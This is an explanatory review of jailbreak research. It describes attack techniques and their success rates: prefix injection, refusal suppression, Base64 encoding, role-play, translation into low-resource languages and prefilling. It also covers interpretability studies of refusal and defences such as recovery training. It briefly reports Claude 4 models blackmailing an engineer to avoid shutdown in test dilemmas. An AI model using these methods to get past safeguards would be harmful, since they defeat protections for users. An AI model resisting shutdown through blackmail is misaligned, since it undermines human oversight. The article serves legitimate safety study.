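# Do Jailbreaks Disable a Language Model's Refusals or Change Its Goals?

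## What a jailbreak could change in a model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Developers train language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with crime, harassment and other harm. This training mostly works on plainly worded requests, but since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users have kept finding ways to reword or reframe requests so that the model no longer refuses.

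*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example of a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 both refused to tell a user what tools they would need to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 answered when the prompt also asked it to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, and Claude answered when the question was hidden in a text encoding. The paper also tested both models on 32 harmful prompts from the two companies' own adversarial testing. When the prompts were unaltered, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. For every prompt, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on each model.

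A prompt cannot change a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so GPT-4 had the same weights when it answered the stop-sign question as when it refused. The jailbreak changed the computation that produced the reply, and it might have done so by altering any of several parts of that computation.

### From pretraining to refusal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A refusal comes about in the same way as any other reply, one token at a time. (Companies often add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs, but those sit outside the model.)

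The probabilities depend on billions of stored numbers, the model's parameters, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across a vast collection of books, web pages and code. The result, called a base model, has no particular tendency to help anyone. Given the stop-sign question, it might continue with an answer, a joke or a second question, depending on what sort of document the text resembles. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting a story or a forum thread well requires some modeling of the people in it, so the model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining.

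To make an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue, with special markers between the user's turn and the assistant's, and train the model further on such dialogues. Part of this training teaches the model to follow instructions, and another part, safety training, teaches it to decline harmful ones. Marks and colleagues describe the whole stage as refining one of the many characters the model can simulate, "the Assistant". A model's persona is the character it enacts in its replies.

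The word "objective" has two meanings here. A training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as prediction error or a score for good replies. Wei and colleagues list three for a typical assistant: language modelling, instruction following and safety. An objective of the model would be a standing aim that guides what it does across many situations. Training that rewards refusals might leave a model with an aim of preventing harm or with a habit of producing apologetic sentences after certain kinds of request, and the refusals alone would look much the same in either case.

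### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and every layer updates that list. The list at a given layer is the token's activation.

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the activation h after layer ℓ is

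h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

so the activation at any depth equals the token's initial list plus everything the layers have added so far. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier text. The activation at the last word of the stop-sign question can therefore reflect the whole question and any text before it, but nothing that follows. The user's message is followed by markers that open the assistant's turn, and at the last of these the model has to produce the first word of its reply. Any information that makes that word more likely to begin an apology or a list of tools must have reached this position. This is why studies of jailbreaks take many of their measurements at the request itself and at the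 markers just before the reply.

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers have found that some properties of a text vary along a line, or direction, in this space. They usually locate the direction by comparing average activations for two sets of prompts, then measure the property by how far an activation lies along it. On a harmfulness direction, the stop-sign question would score high and a question about pruning a hedge would score low. On a refusal direction, the score would be high when the model is about to decline.

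### Reading a signal and testing it

Researchers can find out what information a model's activations contain by training a probe, which is a small classifier, on them. They collect activations for many harmful and harmless requests, train the probe to tell the two kinds apart, and test it on requests that were not used in training. If it sorts those correctly, the activations contain information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

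The presence of that information doesn't show that the model uses it, as Belinkov (2021) stressed in *Probing Classifiers*. An activation can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, which Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information. A probe for harmfulness might therefore work perfectly on a model whose refusals depended on something else.

A probe may also detect something other than what its makers intended. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from harmless prompts and got over 98% accuracy on prompts from the same datasets. On malicious prompts from other datasets, accuracy fell below 45% for every model they tried, and in one case to zero. They then replaced the harmful content in malicious prompts with something innocent but kept the grammar, changing a question about making a bomb, for example,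 into one about making bread. The probes still classed most of these as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the same innocent requests, accuracy mostly recovered. Much of what the probes had learned was phrasing, but they also responded to alarming words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. A probe like this could stop flagging a jailbroken stop-sign question just because the wording had changed, and a careless reader would conclude that the model no longer represented the harm.

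To test whether an activation affects behaviour, researchers can change it and see whether the behaviour changes too. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to decode which tiles lay on which squares. One can then alter the pattern that represents a black tile on a certain square and check whether the network's moves suit the altered board. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and causal methods such as this one to confirm them.

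Three kinds of intervention recur in work on jailbreaks. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. If r is a direction of length one and x an activation, the edited activation is

x′ = x − (x · r) r

which leaves everything at right angles to r untouched. Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead: x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, for instance from the run in which it refused the stop-sign question into the run in which it answered. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used the first two on 13 open chat models. Ablating one direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

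Interventions also have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may change several features at once, or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. An ablation that has no effect proves little, because the model may store the same information elsewhere. A direction that controls refusal also may not be the only structure that does.

### Three explanations of the same answer

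Suppose a jailbreak gets GPT-4 to list the tools for cutting down a stop sign. The model may have mistaken the request for an ordinary hardware question, recognised the vandalism but failed to refuse, or acquired a goal that the vandalism served. A single harmful answer is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because all three could produce the same words. But they predict different activations in the model and different behaviour on other tasks.

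| Explanation | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the reply | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed recognition | Weaker | Weaker, as a consequence | Little change |
| Failed refusal | Intact | Weaker | Little change |
| Changed objective | No fixed prediction | No fixed prediction | New aims, including harm nobody asked for |

If a jailbreak stops a model from recognizing a request as harmful, the refusal mechanism still works but isn't triggered. The harm signal at the end of the request should then be lower than when the same question is asked plainly. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reported this pattern in most of the models it examined, where successful jailbreaks markedly lowered the signal along a harmfulness direction. As a check that the direction represented harmfulness, the study showed that adding it made models refuse harmless questions. This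 is limited evidence, because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and found that adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

The second explanation needs the two signals to be separable in this way, since it has the model registering harm while the refusal fails to follow. It predicts an intact harm signal at the request, a weaker refusal signal where the reply begins, and a return of the refusal when researchers restore that signal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested these predictions on prompts that wrap a harmful request in a persona and a fictional scenario. They paired each harmful request with a benign one of the same topic and form, which guards to some extent against the phrasing problem that Wang and colleagues exposed.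 The average difference in activation between the two sets served as the harm contrast. They then compared the contrast inside the wrapper, δ, with the contrast for the bare requests, r:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A value near one means the contrast has kept its strength along the original direction, and a value near zero means little of it remains. When jailbreaks succeeded, the contrast stayed strong at the request but shrank at the markers before the reply, across three model families. Adding the missing difference back at those markers restored refusals.

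The last of those results is weaker evidence than the first two. Arditi and colleagues showed that steering along the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so a strong enough push would restore refusal under either explanation. A restored refusal is informative when the harm signal was intact before the edit and the model still answers harmless requests after the same edit. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore also applied edits of this kind to the benign requests and checked whether the replies stayed useful.

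The claim that a jailbreak changes a model's goals is larger than the claim that it disables refusals, and it needs evidence from outside the harmful request, because a goal guides behaviour across situations. If the altered prompt had given GPT-4 a new goal, its answers to later requests in the same conversation for a packing list or a few lines of code should sometimes contain harm the user didn't ask for. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) show this kind of spread in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned replies 20% of the time, including assertions that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Models trained in this way still typically refused openly harmful requests,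 whereas models the researchers had trained to stop refusing complied with such requests but showed no comparable spread.

Training can therefore change a model's refusals and its broader conduct independently. A prompt acts only while it remains in the conversation, and may work differently. It is also unclear how much the insecure-code models reveal about objectives. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and researchers disagree about what a model's goals would consist in. The test also would not detect a model whose new goal was to do whatever the user asks. Such a model would not cut corners or cause harm unless asked, so from the outside it would look just like a model whose refusals had failed.

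More than one of these explanations can apply to the same jailbreak. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the reply begins, which would combine failed recognition with failed refusal. A role-play prompt might weaken the refusal by giving the model a persona with no objection to vandalism, while the harm signal stayed strong. Different jailbreaks may also work in different ways. The question that Wei and colleagues hid in an encoding is a plausible case of failed recognition. The question they put to GPT-4 was in plain English, and the prompt prescribed only the opening of the reply, so it is harder to believe that the model missed what the user was asking for.

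## Why safety training leaves gaps

The two attacks on the stop-sign question illustrate two ways that Wei and colleagues say safety training can fail. In the first, which they call competing objectives, the prompt makes refusing conflict with something the model learned strongly in pretraining or instruction training. Asking GPT-4 to open with a phrase of agreement does this, because refusals rarely follow such phrases in ordinary text. The second, which they call mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The model can therefore read some requests, such as the encoded question, in forms that its safety training never covered.

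"Objectives" here means training objectives. The conflict Wei and colleagues describe lies in the formula that developers maximise during training, and the name doesn't imply that GPT-4 weighed one aim against another when it received the question. They write that a model is "vulnerable to choosing pretraining over safety", which is easy to misread as describing a decision.

### What the training formula rewards

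When Wei and colleagues wrote, developers usually did safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare replies to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give replies scores that predict these judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way and reported in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that they were much better than GPT-3 at doing what users intended. OpenAI built on the same objective when it trained GPT-4.

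A model trained on the score alone can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly, and lose general ability along the way. The usual objective therefore has two more terms. Training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ E[log π(z)]

where E stands for an average, x is a prompt, y is a reply drawn from π, and r is the reward model's score. The reference model π_ref is a copy of the language model from before this stage, usually one that developers have already trained to follow instructions. In the last term, z is a passage of pretraining text, so the term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The numbers β and γ set how much the second and third terms count.

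KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

with the sum running over all possible replies. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as π shifts probability to replies that the reference model would rarely produce.

Without the pretraining term, the best possible model has an exact form:

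π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* back into the objective. For each prompt the first two terms become −β KL(π ‖ π*) plus β log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at π = π*.

RLHF multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. In an invented example, the reference model refuses a certain harmful request 20% of the time, a refusal scores 3 points more than an answer, and β is 1. The odds of refusal start at 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by exp(3), about 20, raises them to 5, so the trained model refuses about 83% of the time. Now suppose the response already has an agreeable opening, after which the reference model would refuse only 0.1%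 of the time. The same factor gives odds of about 0.02, so the trained model refuses about 2% of the time. Refusal still earns the same reward, but its advantage would have to rise from 3 points to about 8.5 to bring the refusal rate back to 83%.

The solution describes a perfect optimum, but real training only approaches it on prompts like those it used. Training doesn't guarantee that the multiplying factor applies to other kinds of prompts. On those, the model may behave as the reference model would, refusing, for example, 20% of the time. This is mismatched generalization, where the reward for refusing never took effect, unlike in competing objectives, where it had an effect that was too small.

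### The experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues built attacks from each idea and tested them on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They compared 30 methods, including the unaltered prompt, on the 32 curated prompts from the companies' own testing. They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, but did not grade the answers for accuracy. These models are now several generations old, so the success rates are out of date. The controls are still useful because they show which part of a prompt made an attack succeed.

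| Method | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prompt | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Control: neutral greeting as prefix | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Control: rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64, question and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64, question only | 9% | 0% |
| Many unrelated requests in a row | 44% | 47% |
| Most successful role-play prompt | 75% | 9% |
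| Most successful combination | 94% | 84% |

Prefix injection means asking the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to begin with a neutral greeting instead, the success rate fell from 22% to 6%, so the content of the opening mattered as well as the instruction to use one. Refusal suppression forbids apologies, caveats and the words that refusals usually contain. It worked on 25% of prompts, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules to invite apologies.

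Wei and colleagues explain both attacks in two steps. Instruction training makes the model follow a seemingly harmless request about style, and once an answer has begun, pretraining makes the model far more likely to continue than to refuse. The same reasoning led them to tell models not to use long words, since the models refused in a professional tone that is hard to produce with short words. This attack worked on 22% of prompts with GPT-4 and 25% with Claude.

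The prefix result could partly be luck, though, since it was seven successes against two on only 32 prompts. The refusal suppression result, eight against none, is firmer. Prefix injection also never worked on Claude v1.3, so that model's training must have outweighed whatever effect the opening had. The researchers had no access to the models' weights or training data, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. Other researchers later used open models to measure how much safety training changes the probability of each successive token.

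The main test of mismatched generalization used Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude probably learned to read Base64 from web pages, but their safety training probably included no such unnatural text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, resisted the attack only because it mostly could not read Base64. It answered 3% of the encoded prompts, 91% of its replies were unclear, and it also failed on harmless encoded questions.

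The full attack encoded the question in Base64 and also asked for the reply in Base64, and its success depended on both. When only the question was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% of prompts and Claude none. When only the reply was encoded, the figures were 6% and 3%. If the attack had worked only because safety training did not cover encoded questions, the form of the reply should have mattered much less. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the reply already written affects whether a refusal follows, which is the dependence that prefix injection exploits. Their clearest example of mismatched generalization therefore seems to involve competing objectives as well.

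Undisguised requests can also fall outside safety training. Placing a harmful request in a series of unrelated ones worked nearly half the time on both models, and asking for unusual output formats sometimes worked too.

Combinations of simple attacks worked best. To check that the attacks worked beyond their first 32 prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 write a larger set and kept 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. They did not look at this set until they had collected the data. Together, the three strongest methods got GPT-4 to answer 96% of these prompts and Claude to answer 99%.

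Claude v1.3 also shows the limits of training against a known attack. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Three popular role-play attacks succeeded on 50% to 75% of the curated prompts with GPT-4, but on 0%, 0% and 9% with Claude. However, Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play formats, so it had apparently learned to reject the format more than the harmful content. The training also left Claude vulnerable to the other attacks in the study.

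### Whether larger models have fewer gaps

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not close either kind of gap by themselves. Competing objectives come from what a model is trained to optimize, which does not change with its size. Mismatched generalization could get worse, because a model with new abilities can understand requests written in more forms. For example, GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, but a successor might.

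The first half of this argument is weaker than it may seem, because the formula makes a trade-off unavoidable but doesn't determine how often the model refuses. A larger reward for refusing, a smaller β or a reference model that more readily breaks off after an agreeable opening would each raise the refusal rate, and scale might affect any of them. The study's evidence on size is also mixed. The most successful role-play attack worked on 97% of prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, so the more capable model was safer against that attack. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the two models differed in safety training as well as in ability.

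Translation allows a more systematic test of mismatched generalization, because it changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure and length, and translated them all into 18 languages. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for each, and tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of the harmful requests in the top tier, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese. It answered over 70% in the bottom two tiers, and all of them in Yoruba. The rate rose sharply between the second tier, which includes Korean and Arabic, and the third, which includes Turkish and Hindi.

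Script affected refusals independently of language. Aya-Expanse-8B answered 14% of harmful requests in ordinary Korean script and 98% when the same Korean was written in Latin letters. Its safety training had carried over to Korean, but not to the romanized form.

These rates probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. Ifebi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if an automated judge did not class the reply as a refusal. They discarded replies in the wrong language or under 20 characters, but an off-topic reply from a model that misread romanised Korean would still count as a success. Wei and colleagues would have labelled that reply unclear. Part of the gap may therefore reflect poor comprehension, which one would expect in small models. The study shows that gaps in safety training persisted in open models in 2026, but it provides little evidence about the effect of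 scale because all three models were about the same size.

The study does help show whether a model recognises harmful requests that fall outside its safety training. The researchers trained a separate probe for each language to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the top three tiers, when given one request of each kind, the probes ranked the harmful one higher at least 85% of the time. For Yoruba and Zulu, they fell to near chance in the later layers. So when a model answers a harmful request in Hindi, its activations usually still mark the request as harmful, but the model doesn't refuse. In Yoruba, the model may not recognise the harm at all. This evidence is only suggestive, because a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. But it suggests that mismatched generalization, a gap in training, can lead a model either to miss the harm in a request or to recognise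 it without refusing.

### How far alignment training carries over

Better training data might close these gaps even if larger models alone don't. The clearest evidence comes from another case of mismatched generalization, this time with no attacker involved. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where they acted on their own with software tools, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the data that taught Claude 4 to be harmless consisted of conversations with a user and no tools. The researchers concluded that this gap was largely responsible, and that a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining where safety training gives too little coverage.

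Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test, which cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also reasoned openly about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers then tried conversations much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This training matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

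Training on scenarios close to the test was riskier than the test scores suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Claude v1.3 had the same problem with role-play in 2023. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training makes sense for a problem as narrow as one specific jailbreak. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop only that jailbreak, but an attacker can still use another.

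Kutasov and colleagues' other approach was to train a base model on documents about the principles Anthropic sets out for Claude, and on stories of AIs behaving well, before teaching it to hold a conversation. This is close to what Wei and colleagues suggested in 2023, that fixing competing objectives might require bringing in human values from pretraining onwards. With a large enough set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. In the formula, this training changes the reference model. If the reference model in the invented example refused 5% of the time after an agreeable opening instead of 0.1%, the same 3-point reward would bring refusals to about 51%. However, the researchers did not test this approach on jailbreaks, and they say they have no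 systematic evidence on how their methods scale.

Reinforcement learning can also have broad effects when its data target general traits. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of data meant to reinforce beneficial traits to an otherwise ordinary training mixture. They tested the model on 53 evaluations unlike the training data, on topics including deception, reward hacking and mental health. It did better on 44 of them than a model trained with the same amount of computation but none of the added data, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. For example, it was less deceptive when using tools, although the added data had nothing to do with tools. The gains also persisted under adversarial pressure.

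*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the core experiment on open models, using new data because OpenAI did not release its own. The experiment worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which also became more resistant to prompts that assigned it a hostile persona, but the effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

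Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since the average could have risen nine points even if nothing changed in many contexts. The average is also the wrong measure for jailbreaks, because most users never encounter the remaining gaps, but someone writing a jailbreak searches for them and needs only one.

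In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods and tested them against public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. The improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark, to long simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The result for larger models doesn't show that size alone would close the gaps. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Benchmark scores also can't show how well these models would resist people who keep inventing new attacks.

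## Safety training that acts on the first words of a reply

Wei and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internals to see why an agreeable opening worked. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared open models, token by token, with their base versions from before safety training. The training had mainly changed the models' predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. If those tokens don't begin a refusal, the trained model continues the reply much as the base model would.

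### Why training mostly changes the opening

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of harm, and it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Google's Gemma 7B chat model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

A base model can already carry on from such an opening. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 68.6% of the Llama-2 base model's replies to the same instructions as harmful. The researchers then used a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the reply for the model to continue. With the most effective of five refusal phrases as the prefill, the harmful share fell to 2.1%, and with the least effective it fell to 16.4%. For the Gemma base model the best result was a drop from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither base model had any safety training, but in ordinary text people who start by declining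 a request seldom go on to fulfil it. (The judge counted only replies with the highest harm score, so a base model that rambled after its apology would also have passed as safe.)

Safety training can therefore work by making the model open with a refusal, because pretraining supplies the rest. Developers usually train on whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, but most of those tokens teach the model little. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. In supervised training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The update pushes up the token's score, which the model then converts to a probability, in proportion to 1 − p. For example, if the base model gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.1 as an opening and gives a later word in the same refusal 0.98, the pushes are 0.9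 and 0.02.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, when later tokens are nearly certain, training on them leaves their probabilities close to the base model's. Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, for both refusals and harmful answers. Later tokens therefore still produce sizeable updates, though many probably teach the model which of several suitable words to use. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the concentration of safety training's effects in early tokens to the stronger training signal these tokens receive because they affect every later prediction.

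Reinforcement learning leads to the same place, even at the perfect optimum of the RLHF formula. Let V(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might complete a partial reply s. The optimal model's probability for the next token t is then

π*(t | s) = π_ref(t | s) · V(s, t) / V(s)

where (s, t) is the partial reply with t added. In the earlier invented example, the reference model refused 20% of the time and a refusal earned 3 points more than an answer, with β at 1. Before the first word, V is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1, or about 4.8. After an opening that always leads to a refusal, V is about 20. Training multiplies the probability of that opening by 20/4.8, which takes it from 20% to about 83%. From then on every continuation is a refusal and earns the same reward, so V stays at 20, the ratio is 1, and the later tokens keep the probabilities they had in the reference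 model.

None of this teaches the model to stop once it has begun to answer. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example replies do not produce ones that give half a set of instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it generates itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, and so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. In the extreme case, the probability of a harmful answer h made up of tokens h₁, h₂ and so on is

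π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

and training can bring the whole product to zero by bringing the first factor to zero. The second factor can stay at one. Anyone who supplies h₁ then gets the rest.

### Measuring the change at each token

To see whether real models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They fed these answers to a chat model and its base model and computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at every position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

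An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the trained model opens with a refusal 96% of the time and the base model 10%. If one counts only two outcomes, refusing and not refusing, the divergence is

0.96 ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.90) ≈ 2.05 nats

where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. Forty tokens into a harmful answer, the trained model might give the likeliest next word 52% and the base model 50%. The same sum then comes to about 0.001 nats, and it would take some 2,500 tokens like this one to match the divergence at the opening.

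The measurement compares a base model with a finished chat model, so it includes the effects of all the training in between, such as training to follow instructions and to sound like an assistant. Qi and colleagues mention earlier work in which the difference between base and chat models also faded over the course of ordinary replies. This kind of training may therefore have most of its effect at the start of replies in general, including refusals.

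Further training provides evidence that the opening matters for safety in particular. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. The model had learned to give the first tokens of such answers a very low probability, so the loss and the updates were largest there. The share of harmful replies on the test instructions rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two update steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. In another run, the researchers penalised the model for departing from its original predictions, heavily over the first five tokens and so lightly after that that the later tokens were nearly free to change. Harmful replies reached 88.9% after standard fine-tuning on harmful examples, but only 4.6% with the penalty.

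Shallowness would also explain why several unrelated attacks work, since they all target the opening of the reply and let the model continue from there. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time when its reply was prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. Some attacks search by computer for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely when added to the prompt. Others sample many replies at unusual settings until one starts without a refusal.

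### What the model registers during a prefill

A prefill is a convenient attack to study because it doesn't change the request. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used it on four small open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without a prefill, but only 3 of them after a short agreeable one. Kwon had trained a probe to score harmfulness from 0 to 1 at the last token of the prompt. Across the four models, the requests that were refused without the prefill but answered with it had average scores between 0.91 and 0.98. Harmless requests averaged about 0.06 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

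Kwon acknowledges that part of this result was inevitable, because a prefill comes after the request in the text and so cannot alter the activations there. The experiment does show that the models had formed a strong signal of harm at the request and answered anyway, as expected if refusal had failed but not if recognition had failed. With a weaker prefill, which left 41 requests refused and 29 answered, the model was still more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer.

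Kwon then tried to restore the refusals by steering along the harmfulness direction at different points in the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Start of the reply only | 9% |

The outcome thus depends on an early stretch of the reply longer than a single token. Adding the average difference between the model's activations when refusing and when complying worked better. When Kwon added this difference over the early part of the reply, the model again refused 74% of the requests that had not been used to compute it, while a random vector of the same size restored no refusals. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

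Kwon also tested how the prefill continues to influence the reply by blocking the early reply tokens from attending to it. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in a control that blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. In the Qwen base model, which has no safety training, blocking attention to the prefill reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. So the prefill seems to work mainly because language models tend to continue the text they are given. Kwon found only a small effect specific to safety training: blocking attention to the prefill shifted more probability towards refusing in the chat model than in the base model.

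No single component reliably controlled refusal. Attention in each layer is divided among several heads, which gather information separately, and switching off any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusals intact. On the 70 requests with mixed outcomes, the best single direction predicted refusal with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, and a probe using the full activation reached about 0.85. These results may not contradict Arditi and colleagues, who stopped refusals by ablating one direction. Kwon's tests added single directions to restore refusals, which is a different task, and in one of the four models a single direction did about as well as the full probe.

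The study's main limitation is that Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, the larger with 3.8 billion parameters. The prefill was less effective on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, which still refused 24% of requests. Cutting attention to the prefill reduced harmful content in that model but did not clearly restore refusals. The probe's scores also depended on phrasing, averaging 0.97 for harmful requests from the collection Kwon trained it on and 0.49 for those from another.

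### Training and prompting for later refusals

If models are bad at recovering from a harmful opening because they were never trained to do it, training them to do it should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which the reply starts with part of a harmful answer and then switches abruptly to a refusal. The harmful part was 1 to 100 tokens long half the time and absent otherwise. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, useful.

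| Attack | Harmful replies, original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

After recovery training, the model diverged from the base model well into harmful answers, and it did almost as well as before on a test of general helpfulness. The training also helped against attacks it did not directly imitate, which supports the idea that the attacks share a cause. But the optimised strings still worked about half as often as before, so shallow safety training can't be the only reason they work.

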